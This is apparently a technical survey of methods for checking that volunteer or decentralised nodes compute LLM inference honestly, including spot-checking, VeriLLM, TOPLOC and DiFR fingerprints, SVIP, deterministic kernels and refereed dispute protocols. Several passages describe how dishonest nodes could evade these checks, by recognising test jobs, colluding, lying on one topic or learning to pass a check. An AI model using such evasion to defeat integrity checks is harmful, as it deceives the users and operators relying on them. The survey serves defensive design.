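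Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, compared this with plain voting. He simulated 200 nodes working through ten batches of 10,000 jobs, and ran each simulation 100 times. With 20% dishonest nodes, credibility reduced errors to one in a million and made the computation take about three times as long as with no protection. He extrapolated, without simulating it, that a plain majority vote would make it take more than 32 times as long. For less demanding error targets, credibility sometimes less than doubled the time, because many jobs didn't need a second copy.

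Spot-checking can also work when so many nodes are dishonest that they would win most votes. In one of the thesis's simulations, 70% of the nodes were dishonest, but spot-checking with a blacklist kept false results to about 4.5%.

All of these simulated nodes cheated at random and at a constant rate, rather than building up a good record and then exploiting it. Sarmenta recognises that real nodes might do this, and suggests giving less credibility to results that arrive later in a batch. The most trusted nodes pose the greatest danger, since the server accepts their results without a second copy. Fifteen years after the thesis, researchers had studied the method in detail only in theory, so Sakai and Fukushi (2016) built a working system, described in *A Reliable Volunteer Computing System with Credibility-based Voting*.

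### When nodes can recognise a check

Spot-checking assumes that a node can't tell a check from an ordinary job. A dishonest node that can tell them apart will answer the checks correctly and cheat on the rest, and each check it passes will raise its credibility with the server. Watanabe and Fukushi (2010), in *Generalized Spot-Checking for Reliable Volunteer Computing*, call creating unrecognisable checks an open problem. They argue that without such checks, credibility-based voting can hardly guarantee correct results.

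In an example from Sarmenta, volunteers search for the key to an encrypted message, and the right answer to nearly every job is "not found". A node that returns this answer without searching will fail only a check whose answer is "found". The server knows few such jobs, and if it reuses them, nodes can learn to recognize them.

Watanabe and Fukushi respond by dropping the assumption that checks are perfect. Their formula for credibility allows for nodes recognising some checks. It also lets the server use ordinary votes as checks. When several nodes do the same job, each one passes if it agrees with the majority and fails otherwise. Every check is then a real job, so nodes can't tell checks apart from other work. Sarmenta had simulated a version of this, which reduced the slowdown from about 3.5 to about 2.5 for an error rate of one in a million without a permanent blacklist. He warned against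 relying on it before nodes have earned some credibility in other ways, because a false majority could get honest nodes banned.

In *Modeling and Performance Evaluation of Colluding Attack in Volunteer Computing Systems* (2012), Watanabe, Funabiki and colleagues simulated the method with 100 nodes, 35 of them dishonest. The error rate stayed below the chosen target, whether 5% or 1%, even when all the dishonest nodes returned the same false answers. A colluding group might win one vote, but its members soon lost others. The server then threw out all their results and recounted the earlier votes. In the same time, the method finished about twice as many jobs as voting that always requires two matching results.

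These colluders also cheated at random, whether or not they were likely to win the vote. Nodes that cheated only when they held every copy of a job would never lose a vote. Silaghi and colleagues conceded that their method has the same gap.

Plausible checks should be easier to invent for a language model, since almost any text could be a real request. But a node that lies only about one subject will pass every check on other subjects, even if it can't tell checks from real requests. The detection formula assumes that a false answer is as likely to be checked as a true one. For a targeted lie, that holds only if the checks are drawn from users' real requests.

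### The validators proposed for Petals

Borzunov and colleagues first proposed validators for Petals as part of a reward scheme. A few validators would regularly visit every server and give its owner points for taking part, to spend on faster service. If a server failed one of their disguised tests, the validators could ban it and take back its points.

The 2023 paper presents validator checks as a possible extension and reports no deployment or trial of them. It is therefore unknown how often validators would catch a bad node, or ban a good one because its GPU rounds differently. Realistic text may also not be enough to disguise the tests, because a few machines that regularly visit every server behave differently from a user who opens a chain of servers to hold a conversation.

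### Choosing the sample after the answer

The verifier has less need to disguise its checks if it chooses what to check only after the node has committed to its results. Sarmenta mentions an early version in which nodes submit intermediate values with their results and the server compares a random few with the correct values. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar principle to language models that run in stages on different machines.

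VeriLLM keeps its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that nobody can quietly change it. Programs on the blockchain, called smart contracts, hold the participants' deposits and pay rewards or fines automatically. A request goes through these steps:

1. For each stage, a scheduler randomly picks one node to do the work and several others to verify it. It publishes a proof that the choice really was random. All of these nodes have paid a deposit beforehand.
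2. The working nodes generate the answer. For every token, each of them signs a commitment to its activations, a hash that fixes all the numbers but allows the node to reveal some of them later. The scheduler passes the activations along and keeps a copy.
3. Once the answer is complete, each verifier gets the recorded inputs to its stage and recomputes the stage for all tokens. It then publishes a commitment to its own activations for the last token.
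4. Only now does the scheduler send it the working node's activations. The verifier compares the two sets, allowing for rounding, and commits to a verdict without revealing it.
5. The scheduler draws random positions in the last token's activations. The verifiers reveal their verdicts and their numbers at those positions, and the smart contract compares these numbers with the working node's.
6. The majority verdict stands, and the contract pays out rewards and fines. A working node that the verifiers have rejected can appeal once to a larger group.

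Unlike Sarmenta's server, VeriLLM recomputes all of the work and samples the work of the verifiers. Since most nodes are honest most of the time, a verifier could approve everything without checking and nearly always be right. Economists of blockchains call this the verifier's dilemma. In VeriLLM, a lazy verifier would have to commit to activations it hasn't computed, then reveal some of them at positions it couldn't predict. By the same detection formula, if 5% of its numbers are wrong, revealing 60 of the numbers exposes it with 95% probability. Invented activations would be wrong nearly everywhere, so revealing a handful is enough to expose the verifier.

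### Paying verifiers to do the work

VeriLLM uses peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports match those of others who did the same task independently. If more than half of the verifiers' results lie close together, the system treats those results as correct. In the paper's example, each verifier in that majority earns 6 units and every other verifier loses 2. The node being checked also earns 6 if its result matches the majority's and loses 2 if it doesn't.

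An appeal costs the working node 8 units. If it wins, it gets them back and ends up with 6. If it loses, it is down 10 in total. With a probability *p* of winning, it can expect

$$6p-10(1-p)=16p-10,$$

which is better than accepting a loss of 2 whenever *p* is above one half. As long as most verifiers in the network are honest, it therefore pays an honest node to appeal and a dishonest node not to.

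By the paper's formula, the larger group needs about 26 verifiers to be right with 99% probability if 80% of the network is honest, and more than 230 if only 60% is. The formula overestimates the number needed, but a volunteer network is unlikely to have even 100 spare nodes with the same layers. The payments also favor colluders when they make up most of a group, because they earn rewards for agreeing on a false result while the honest verifiers pay the fines.

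### One honest verifier or an honest majority

Wang and colleagues state their assumption about verifiers in two different ways. Their main argument requires an honest majority across the network, but when discussing limitations, they write that the system needs at least one honest verifier per task.

Suppose 20% of nodes are dishonest and three verifiers check a stage. The chance that all three are dishonest is 0.8%, but the chance that at least two are is 10.4%. One honest verifier can't outvote two dishonest ones. According to the paper, it could instead publish a cryptographic proof that the computation was wrong, but the introduction describes such proofs as impractical for models of this kind because they take several orders of magnitude more computation than running the model. An appendix also allows any verifier to demand a second group, which again decides by majority, though the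 example payments cover only appeals by the node that did the work. One honest verifier might therefore be enough to challenge a result, but resolving the dispute correctly still takes an honest majority in the wider network.

### The claimed cost of 1%

Wang and colleagues estimate that verifying an answer takes about 1% of the GPU time needed to produce it. A verifier already has the whole text, so it can process all the tokens together instead of one at a time. The amount of arithmetic is similar, but GPUs spend much of their time during generation fetching weights from memory. The verifier saves time mostly by using each weight it fetches for many tokens at once.

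Their own measurements are somewhat higher. With a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, a request took 1.37 seconds. Verification accounted for 2.4% of that and the blockchain steps for another 1.1%, although the accompanying text gives an average overhead of 0.78%. These figures measure waiting time with the verifiers working in parallel, but three verifiers would use three times as much computing as one.

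Even so, checking a random sample takes far less compute than generating every answer twice. As with replication, each stage needs several nodes that hold the same layers, but these nodes can serve other users between checks. Checking also reduces privacy, because the first stage's verifiers receive the user's prompt and the full answer, so more strangers can read the conversation.

### What the tests covered

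The tests of VeriLLM used one model, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on ten machines in a local network. Simulated nodes ran the model at 8-bit precision, stopped an answer early or passed off forged output as the model's own, and simulated verifiers skipped their work. The system detected at least 99.8% of each kind of cheating, within three seconds on average.

All of these are ways of avoiding work, and most of them change a large part of a node's output. The tests did not include a node that does all its work but alters a few activations in one conversation. VeriLLM recomputes the affected tokens, so it has a better chance of catching such a node than a method that checks 5% of jobs. But a verifier bases its verdict on statistics over many numbers, and a small change may not shift those statistics enough to be detected.

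A separate test of the tolerance found that verifiers would miss 0.15% of dishonest results and wrongly reject 1.9% of honest ones. In a mostly honest network where 20 of 1,000 results are dishonest, verifiers would flag practically all 20, along with about 19 of the 980 honest ones, so nearly half of the accused nodes would be innocent. A vote among several verifiers reduces these mistakes if the verifiers err independently, but probably not if the cause is a working node whose GPU rounds unusually.

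The tests also leave out larger models, slow internet connections, and real participants with money at stake who might collude. VeriLLM doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include many of the largest open models. It also can't yet check a node that runs a user's LoRA adapter. Wang and colleagues expect both to need new forms of commitment.

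## Comparing activations when honest machines differ

VeriLLM and several other systems judge a node by its activations because the text alone is weak evidence. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on 90,000 prompts to distinguish a 13-billion-weight model's answers from those of six smaller models. It wrongly rejected 36% of the larger model's answers and wrongly accepted 59% of the smaller models' answers. A different model produces clearly different activations, but two honest GPUs running the same model also produce slightly different ones.

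In most of these systems, the node condenses some of its activations into a fingerprint, a summary small enough to send with every answer. The verifier, which has the same weights, runs the prompt and the answer through the model, makes its own fingerprint and measures the difference between the two. It accepts any difference up to a fixed tolerance. As in VeriLLM, the verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts this at three to five times the speed of generating them.

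### Setting the tolerance

A check with a tolerance can fail in two ways. It raises a false alarm when it rejects an honest result, and it misses a cheat when it accepts a false one. Suppose honest nodes differ from the verifier by 10 units on average, and nodes that run a compressed model differ by 20. In both groups the differences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. These numbers are invented, but they show what happens when the tolerance moves:

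| Tolerance | False alarms | Missed cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 16% | 1% |
| 15 | 5% | 5% |
| 17 | 1% | 16% |

The two groups overlap, so the verifier cannot use a tolerance that makes both errors rare. But if it averages ten results from the same node before comparing, the standard deviation shrinks to about 0.95, and with a tolerance of 15 each error happens less than once in ten million cases.

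That calculation assumes the node cheats on all ten results. If it cheats on only one, its average rises from 10 to 11, well within the tolerance. The calculation also assumes the honest differences are independent, but a GPU that rounds unusually may shift all ten results in the same direction.

### What TOPLOC sends and compares

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) designed a fingerprint for networks of GPUs contributed by strangers, like the one their company, Prime Intellect, runs. The fingerprint summarises the last layer's activations, which depend on everything the earlier layers computed.

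For every 32 tokens, the node picks the 128 activations furthest from zero, because large values are more reliable to compare. A value near zero is often the sum of large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so a tiny rounding difference in those terms can change it completely.

The verifier needs both the values and their positions. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, each token has 4,096 activations, so 32 tokens have 131,072 possible positions, and a plain list of positions would take more space than the values. TOPLOC avoids the list by encoding the pairs of positions and values as a polynomial, a formula that returns each value when given its position. For two pairs, a straight line is enough. If position 3 holds the value 10 and position 7 holds 18, the line is 2*x* + 4, and the node sends the numbers 2 and 4. A verifier that finds its own largest values at positions 3 and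 7 puts those positions into the formula and gets 10 and 18.

With 128 pairs, the polynomial has 128 coefficients. The node calculates them modulo a prime number so that each fits in two bytes. Another two bytes hold a divisor. Both sides divide each position by it and keep the remainder, so that the positions fit in two bytes too. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the 262 kilobytes that all the activations would need. For a 500-token answer, the total is about 4 kilobytes.

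The verifier then does the following:

1. It runs the text through the model and finds its own 128 largest activations.
2. It puts their positions into the node's polynomial and reads off the values.
3. It compares each value with its own. A 16-bit number of this type consists of a sign, an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier counts the exponents that don't match. For the values whose exponents do match, it calculates the mean and the median difference between the mantissas.
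4. It rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents fail to match, if the mean difference is above 10 or if the median is above 8.

A position that is on the verifier's list but not on the node's gives a practically arbitrary value, so it usually counts as a mismatch. This happens between honest machines too, because rounding can decide which activation ranks 128th and which ranks 129th. The limit of 38 mismatches allows for this. The mantissa has 128 steps, so a difference of 10 is between 4% and 8% of the number.

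### What the 100% figure covers

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every substitution they tested and never rejected an honest result. The dishonest nodes ran a different model from the one they claimed, changed the prompt, or computed at a different precision (16 bits versus 32). The honest runs used different types and numbers of GPUs and different implementations of attention, the part of each layer that draws on earlier tokens.

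A different model changes nearly everything in the last layer, so these cases are easy to tell apart. A perfect score on them doesn't give the error rate for cases that differ less. Ong and colleagues list 8-bit formats and small changes among the method's limits, and a volunteer might use 8-bit weights to save memory. None of the simulated nodes tried to evade the check.

Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds, meant to work for all models, fails to detect minor deviations such as lower precision. The problem seems to be mostly the thresholds. When they fitted a threshold to each model instead, they needed only a few tokens to detect from TOPLOC's fingerprints that weights had been cut to 4 bits. A network that uses TOPLOC should therefore calibrate the thresholds for every model it offers, which requires a trusted collection of honest results.

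Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (July 2025) describes a public run, begun that June, in which the median check took one twenty-fifth as much work as repeating the original computation. The verifier still needs the whole model, so a Petals user with an ordinary computer would have to leave the checking to someone else.

### A fingerprint doesn't show who chose the words

TOPLOC's fingerprint covers the computation up to the last layer and stops before sampling, the step that picks each token. It shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, such fingerprints prove only that an answer can be reconstructed. The first version of TOPLOC therefore could not detect a node that sampled by a different rule or inserted its own words.

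Petals avoids this problem because the client does the sampling. But it arises in networks like Gaia, where one node produces the whole answer, and in Prime Intellect's pipeline, where the last node picks each token.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) announced a second version, TOPLOC v2, that also checks sampling. (It can trace an error to a stage as well.) It relies on a common way of sampling known as the Gumbel-max trick. The model gives each token *i* a score $\ell_i$, the computer adds a random number $g_i$, and the token with the highest total wins:

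$$t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i).$$

*T* is the temperature, which sets how much chance matters. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

Computers produce such random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the node has to use an agreed seed, the verifier can add the same numbers to its own scores and see which token the node should have chosen. The choice still looks random to the reader, but the node has almost no freedom in making it.

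According to Prime Intellect, the check tolerates different GPU types and ways of splitting the model, and has a measurable margin of error. Neither the June announcement nor the July release gives that margin or any detection rates. The July release described the paper on the method as "coming soon".

### DiFR's check on output tokens

Karvonen and colleagues use the same principle in Token-DiFR and publish detailed measurements. The verifier calculates how far the total for the node's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the verifier's highest total is 21.40, for "know", and the total for "have" is 21.37. If the node returned "have", the shortfall is 0.03, which ordinary rounding could explain. If it returned a word with a total of 17.4, the shortfall is 4, which rounding very rarely explains. The verifier caps extreme values and averages the shortfalls over many tokens. The node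 doesn't have to compute or send anything extra.

The group tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, on 2,000 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens. Over 98% of the tokens from honest nodes exactly matched those the verifier expected. This high match rate makes the check strict, but it also means that a node running a slightly worse model usually returns the expected token. Those matching tokens don't help detect the worse model, so the verifier needs a large sample.

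Activation-DiFR, the group's other check, gets more information from each token by comparing activations. The node and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix *P*. Each multiplies its list *a* of thousands of activations by *P* to get a much shorter list, *Pa*. Such random projections roughly preserve distances, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, so if the original activations are far apart, the short lists will usually be far apart too. The node sends its short list, and the verifier measures the distance to its own.

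The table gives the results for the 30-billion-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The scores count only tolerances that reject at most 1% of honest samples. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the node changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights cut to 4 bits | 0.79 with 100 tokens, 0.98 with 300, 1.00 with 1,000 | 0.99 with 2 tokens, 1.00 with 4 |
| Stored keys and values cut to 8 bits | 0.72 with 1,000 tokens, 0.93 with 3,000, 1.00 with 10,000 | 0.70 with 4 tokens, 0.93 with 8, 1.00 with 16 |
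| Wrong random seed | 0.87 with 30 tokens, 1.00 with 100 | 0.51 with 16 tokens |
| Temperature raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 with 10,000 tokens | 0.51 with 16 tokens |

Comparing activations needs hundreds of times fewer tokens to detect lower precision, but it misses changes in sampling, for the same reason as the first TOPLOC. Token-DiFR identifies a wrong seed from a single paragraph, but it missed the change in temperature even with 10,000 tokens, because the honest sample included different GPUs whose differences hid the effect. When the node and verifier used the same type of GPU and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

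A single suspicious token is weak evidence of cheating. Samplers usually discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, and rounding can push a token across that cut-off. For Llama 3.1, the verifier would have discarded about one honest token in 2,500, even when it used the same type of GPU as the node. At that rate, nearly a fifth of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one such token.

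The closest these tests came to occasional interference was a simulated fault that affected 1% of tokens. In its hardest version, the sampler picked at random between the two most likely tokens. Averaging failed to detect this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a statistic that counts only the very largest shortfalls detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens, about 100 of which came from the faulty sampler. The tests don't include the much harder case of a node that changes one word in one conversation.

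The group did test one form of evasion. An older and simpler check measures how likely the node's tokens are, on average, under the verifier's model. When a simulated node adjusted its output to match the honest average, that check did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. This is good evidence for using a shared seed, though it covers only one strategy.

### When honest software looks dishonest

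The tolerance depends on which machines the verifier counts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues tried to include several GPU types and two software packages, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs in Transformers differed from the verifier about as much as runs with the stored keys and values cut to 8 bits. The group left these Transformers runs out of the main results because a tolerance wide enough to accept them would also have accepted the lower precision. A volunteer network would have to either ban a common software package or let some cheating through.

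Fingerprints also have to be larger when the GPUs differ. To detect the 8-bit keys and values almost perfectly (an overall score of 0.999), Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when node and verifier both had H200 GPUs, but 7.25 bytes, about 26 times as much, when the node had an A100 instead. TOPLOC needed 0.56 bytes with matching GPUs and 32 with different ones. Even 32 bytes per token is tiny next to the activations that Petals nodes send each other, so a network could easily handle the larger fingerprints. The bigger drawback is that the verifier has to check more tokens before it can decide.

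Karvonen and colleagues also tried Token-DiFR on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. They always asked for the most likely token, so they didn't need a shared seed. One company's output was close to that of the original 16-bit model, and another's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older template for the instructions that surround the user's message, which probably explains much of the difference. A high score therefore means the node did something the verifier didn't expect, which may or may not be cheating.

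A change of date can also cause a false alarm. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their test runs extended past midnight, the new date alone changed the answers to up to 37.6% of problems.

### SVIP, a check without the model

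TOPLOC and DiFR both need a verifier that can run the model. SVIP, a method by Sun and colleagues, removes this requirement, so a user with an ordinary computer could do the checking.

A trusted platform trains a small network to perform an artificial task using one model's last-layer activations. The small network does badly with activations from any other model. When the user sends a prompt, the node runs part of this network on its activations for that prompt and returns about 1,000 numbers. The user's computer calculates the expected answer to the task from the prompt and a secret that the platform has given only to the user. It accepts the node's numbers if they lead to an answer close enough to the expected one. This takes less than a hundredth of a second and about 1.4 gigabytes of memory.

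The platform sets the tolerance so that about 5% of honest results fail. In tests with five models of 13 to 70 billion weights, 3.0% to 4.4% of honest results failed, and at most 2.4% of results from smaller models passed. These rates are for single prompts. The researchers calculate that with 30 prompts, both rates fall below one in 100,000 if errors on different prompts are independent.

Sun and colleagues looked harder for ways around their own check than the other groups did. When the check used no secret, a node could pass 99.9% of the time without running any model. Even with a secret, a node running a smaller model could learn to pass more than half the checks after seeing several hundred prompts under the same secret. So they replace the secret every 400 to 600 prompts and retrain the whole system after about 200,000 secrets.

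All the substitute models in the tests had 7 billion weights or fewer. A volunteer who runs the right model at lower precision would produce activations much closer to an honest machine's, and the main results don't cover that case. The check also uses only the activations for the prompt, so it gives no direct evidence about how the node produced its answer. For a system like Petals, the platform would need a separate trained network for every stage.

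### Making honest machines agree

The other approach is to remove the rounding differences. If every honest node returned exactly the same bits, the verifier could compare hashes without a tolerance.

The differences that Thinking Machines attributes to batch size disappear if the software always adds numbers in the same order, however many requests it is processing. The company published GPU routines, called batch-invariant kernels, that do this. According to Karvonen and colleagues, before publishing them it sent the same prompt to a 235-billion-weight model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a smaller model using the new kernels gave identical output in all 1,000 runs.

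The cost is speed, because GPU software normally picks whichever order of addition is fastest for the current batch. Estimates vary a lot:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives a slowdown of 61.5% for the original kernels. SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, reduced this to an average of 34% with two of its three implementations of attention. LMSYS still recommended the feature mainly for debugging.
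- In tests for *LLM-42*, the new kernels did one large matrix multiplication at 37% of the usual speed. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed reproducible output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.
- DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, from April 2026, claims minimal overhead for its own kernels and almost none when generating text. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, cites this figure.

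The DeepSeek figure suggests that much of the early overhead came from unoptimised code. *LLM-42* presents a method intended to avoid the overhead altogether. The method generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes the latest tokens in fixed-size groups with a fixed order of addition. If a recomputed token differs from the original, generation goes back to that token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never need to go back, and requests that don't need reproducible output skip the recomputation.

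### Whether exact agreement survives a change of GPU

All these methods assume one type of GPU. Batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition within a program, but different types of GPU have different circuits for multiplying matrices, which round differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* adds that results also change with the number of GPUs that share each layer. Petals largely avoids the second problem because it splits the model between layers rather than within them. Cankaya got identical results when dividing a model this way over one, two and four A100s.

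To measure how much the GPU type matters, Cooper and colleagues gave maths and science problems to three small models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, always taking the most likely token. Depending on the model and the set of problems, between 31% and 100% of answers differed between at least one pair of GPUs.

Higher precision reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. LayerCast, which Yuan, Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. In the tests by Cooper and colleagues, at most 0.51% of answers then differed. They also found that the number of changed tokens falls in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times more precision gives about a tenth as many changes, but never zero.

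Their own system, ReproFuse, sets the order of every addition in a matrix multiplication based only on the sizes of the matrices. It also uses the GPU's general-purpose units, which follow a published standard for rounding, instead of the specialised matrix circuits. The multiplications then gave identical bits on all three GPU types. The answers matched in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, and differed on one problem in the twelfth. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

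Machines that produce identical text can still have different activations. ReproFuse leaves the attention calculation unchanged, and the H100 does it slightly differently from the A100 and the L40S. The gap between the two leading tokens was the same to the last bit at 98.4% of positions when comparing the A100 with the L40S, but at only 9.6% when comparing the H100 with the others. A verifier comparing hashes of activations would still reject most honest results from an H100. Cooper and colleagues tested only Nvidia server GPUs, and they call agreement between GPUs from different manufacturers an open problem.

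### Reproducing each machine's own rounding

Cankaya instead allows results to differ between machines. He tested unmodified software and found that its results nearly always repeat exactly under the same conditions. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. For everything else, a node has to record its GPU model, the exact weights, how it splits the model across GPUs, its software versions and the batch size at each step. A verifier with this record can reproduce the result to the last bit. It doesn't need to see the other requests in the batch, since only their number affected the result.

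The verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPU models on an ordinary processor. For a 4-billion-weight model, it correctly predicted all 71 million numbers he compared in an attention calculation. The imitation takes at least ten times as much computing as the arithmetic alone. He estimates that checking 3,200 texts a day from a large model, each 6,000 tokens long, would take at least 30 server processors.

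Cankaya assumes an inspector who checks a data centre under an agreement between states, a much more orderly setting than a network of volunteers' computers. Activations changed by 1% to 5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of Nvidia's software, so a volunteer who installed an update and forgot to report it would fail an exact check. The network would also need a rounding profile for every gaming card its members own, but the published tests cover only server GPUs.

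An exact check also loses some of the speed advantage of fingerprints. Processing a finished text all at once rounds differently from generating it token by token, so the verifier has to imitate the original steps. TOPLOC and DiFR can use the faster method of processing the text all at once because their tolerances allow for the rounding differences.

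## Finding which machine was wrong

Suppose a verifier finds that the final activations of a ten-stage chain are far from the ones it computed itself. At least one node returned false numbers, but the failed check doesn't show which. If only the third node did, the outputs of the seven honest nodes after it are also wrong, because those nodes ran their stages correctly on bad input.

### Two ways to check a stage

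A verifier can rerun the whole chain from the prompt and compare each node's activations with those of this clean chain. Or it can rerun a single stage on the input that its node actually received. Let $M_j$ be the calculation that stage *j* should perform, $a_j$ the activations its node sent, and $c_j$ the activations at the same point in the clean chain, so that $c_j = M_j(c_{j-1})$. The two tests are then

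$$a_j \approx c_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_j \approx M_j(a_{j-1}).$$

If the third node's output is badly wrong, both tests detect it. In the comparison with the clean chain, stages 3 to 10 will probably all fail, and the verifier attributes the error to the earliest failed stage.

Comparing outputs with the clean chain identifies the wrong node when an error starts small and grows. Suppose the tolerance is 1 unit, the third node's output is off by 0.8, and each later stage enlarges the difference by 20%. The difference is 0.96 after stage 4 and 1.15 after stage 5, so the verifier flags the fifth node, even though it computed its stage correctly. If the verifier instead reruns stage 5 on the input the fifth node received, the result almost exactly matches that node's output, and the node passes.

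Checking stages on their actual inputs is also easier to divide among verifiers, because each verifier needs the weights of only one stage and they can check all the stages in parallel. But it takes more data. A stage's output depends on the keys and values it has stored for earlier tokens, so the verifier needs every input the node has received since the conversation began. The verifier also has to be sure these are the real inputs, since an accused node can always claim it received something else.

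### A record of who sent what

VeriLLM, a design by Wang and colleagues, uses signatures to settle a node's claim that it received false input. Each node signs the commitment to its activations, and the scheduler adds its own signature whenever it carries activations from one node to the next. If the fifth node makes such a claim, the signatures show whether the fourth node sent false activations or the scheduler changed them on the way.

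The activations take up much more space than the signatures. For BLOOM at 16 bits per number, one token's activations take up about 29 kilobytes, so saving them after each of ten stages for a 500-token answer takes 143 megabytes. That is manageable for one conversation, and Petals clients already keep such copies in case a node disappears. Storing everyone's conversations until the time for complaints has passed is a bigger burden for a network.

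A signed record stops a node from later changing what it reported, but it doesn't show that the reported values are correct. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) distinguishes between the two. Its system divides a model into chunks of about half a layer, and the provider commits to the activations at every boundary between chunks. An outside service must record these commitments before anyone draws the sample of chunks that the provider must prove cryptographically.

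In the largest test, a provider ran Llama-2-70B, an 80-layer model split into 163 chunks. It proved five chunks: the first and last, which the system always checks, and three chosen at random. This took 21 minutes on a server with 2 terabytes of memory. The proof was under 5 megabytes, and checking it took 46 seconds and did not require the model's weights. If one of the other 161 chunks was false, the chance of sampling it was 3 in 161, just under 2%. Even if the same chunk were false every time, it would take 37 audits to have a 50% chance of finding it.

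### Replaying the chain after a failure

TOPLOC v2, as Prime Intellect describes it, checks individual stages only if the final output fails. The network treats a pass as evidence that every stage was honest. After a failure, the verifier replays the fingerprints stage by stage until it reaches the first faulty node, then rejects the output and cuts that node's reward. Prime Intellect announced the method for a public run that split large models across contributors' machines, and reports that more than 1,250 GPUs joined within three days.

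This saves work when most answers are correct. It requires a trusted verifier with access to all the stages and a final check that catches every error that matters, because accepting a wrong output means accepting every stage that produced it. *SENTINEL* (2026), a system for training, instead places trusted verifier nodes between the stages to monitor them as they run.

At TOPLOC's original size, fingerprints for ten stages and 500 tokens take only about 41 kilobytes, roughly 1/3,500 of the space BLOOM's full activations need. But nobody can rebuild the activations from a fingerprint, so a verifier that has only fingerprints can't rerun a stage on its actual input. It has to recompute the chain from the prompt and may blame a later node. Prime Intellect doesn't specify which input its replay uses, and its two announcements don't include the replay's overhead or error rate.

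### Halving the disagreement

Dispute protocols are meant for a referee who, like most Petals users, can't redo the work but can question two parties who both claim to have done it.

Suppose two providers run the same 80-layer model on the same prompt and return different outputs. They started with the same numbers and ended with different ones, so there must be a layer that they entered in agreement and left in disagreement. The referee asks both for a hash of their activations after layer 40. If the hashes match, it searches layers 41 to 80, and if they differ, layers 1 to 40. It then halves the remaining range again. The range shrinks from 80 layers to 40, 20, 10, 5, at most 3, at most 2, and finally 1, which takes at most seven rounds. For *n* layers the number is

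$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil,$$

and for 80 it is 7 because $2^6 = 64$ is too few and $2^7 = 128$ is enough. The referee then runs that one layer itself and sees which provider got it wrong. In a chain of volunteers, the layer also identifies the node, because the directory lists who holds it.

Halving saves the referee's time. It doesn't save the providers any, since both must already have run the whole model.

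### Verde: one honest provider is enough

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), from the company Gensyn, adapted this idea to machine learning. The cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum had proposed it for ordinary programs under the name refereed delegation. The client gives a job to two or more providers and settles any disagreement as above. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote can fail when most are dishonest.

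If every provider is dishonest and they disagree, the protocol exposes all but one of them and accepts the last one's false result. If they all return the same false result, no dispute begins. The client therefore depends on choosing providers who are unlikely to collude, but one person may run several providers on an open network.

Verde covers training as well as inference. A training run may have many thousands of steps, so the search first has to find the step at which the providers parted:

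1. During training, each provider saves *N* checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state at regular intervals, and hashes them.
2. The referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds the first interval that ends in disagreement. With fewer than 100 short hashes, it is quicker to send them all at once than to search by halving.
3. The providers rerun that interval, save *N* checkpoints within it, and repeat until they are down to one step.
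4. For that step, each provider sends a hash for every operation, which covers the operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
5. If the providers disagree about what went into the operation, the referee can settle this by tracing the input to its source. If they disagree only about what came out, it runs the operation.

Running one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. The providers rerun a share of the training equal to

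$$\frac1N+\frac1{N^2}+\frac1{N^3}+\dots=\frac1{N-1}.$$

With 20 checkpoints this is 5.3%, and storing the weights of an 8-billion-weight model takes a few hundred gigabytes. With 100 checkpoints the share falls to 1%, but the storage grows to a few terabytes. Neither storage figure includes the optimizer's records, which are twice the size of the weights.

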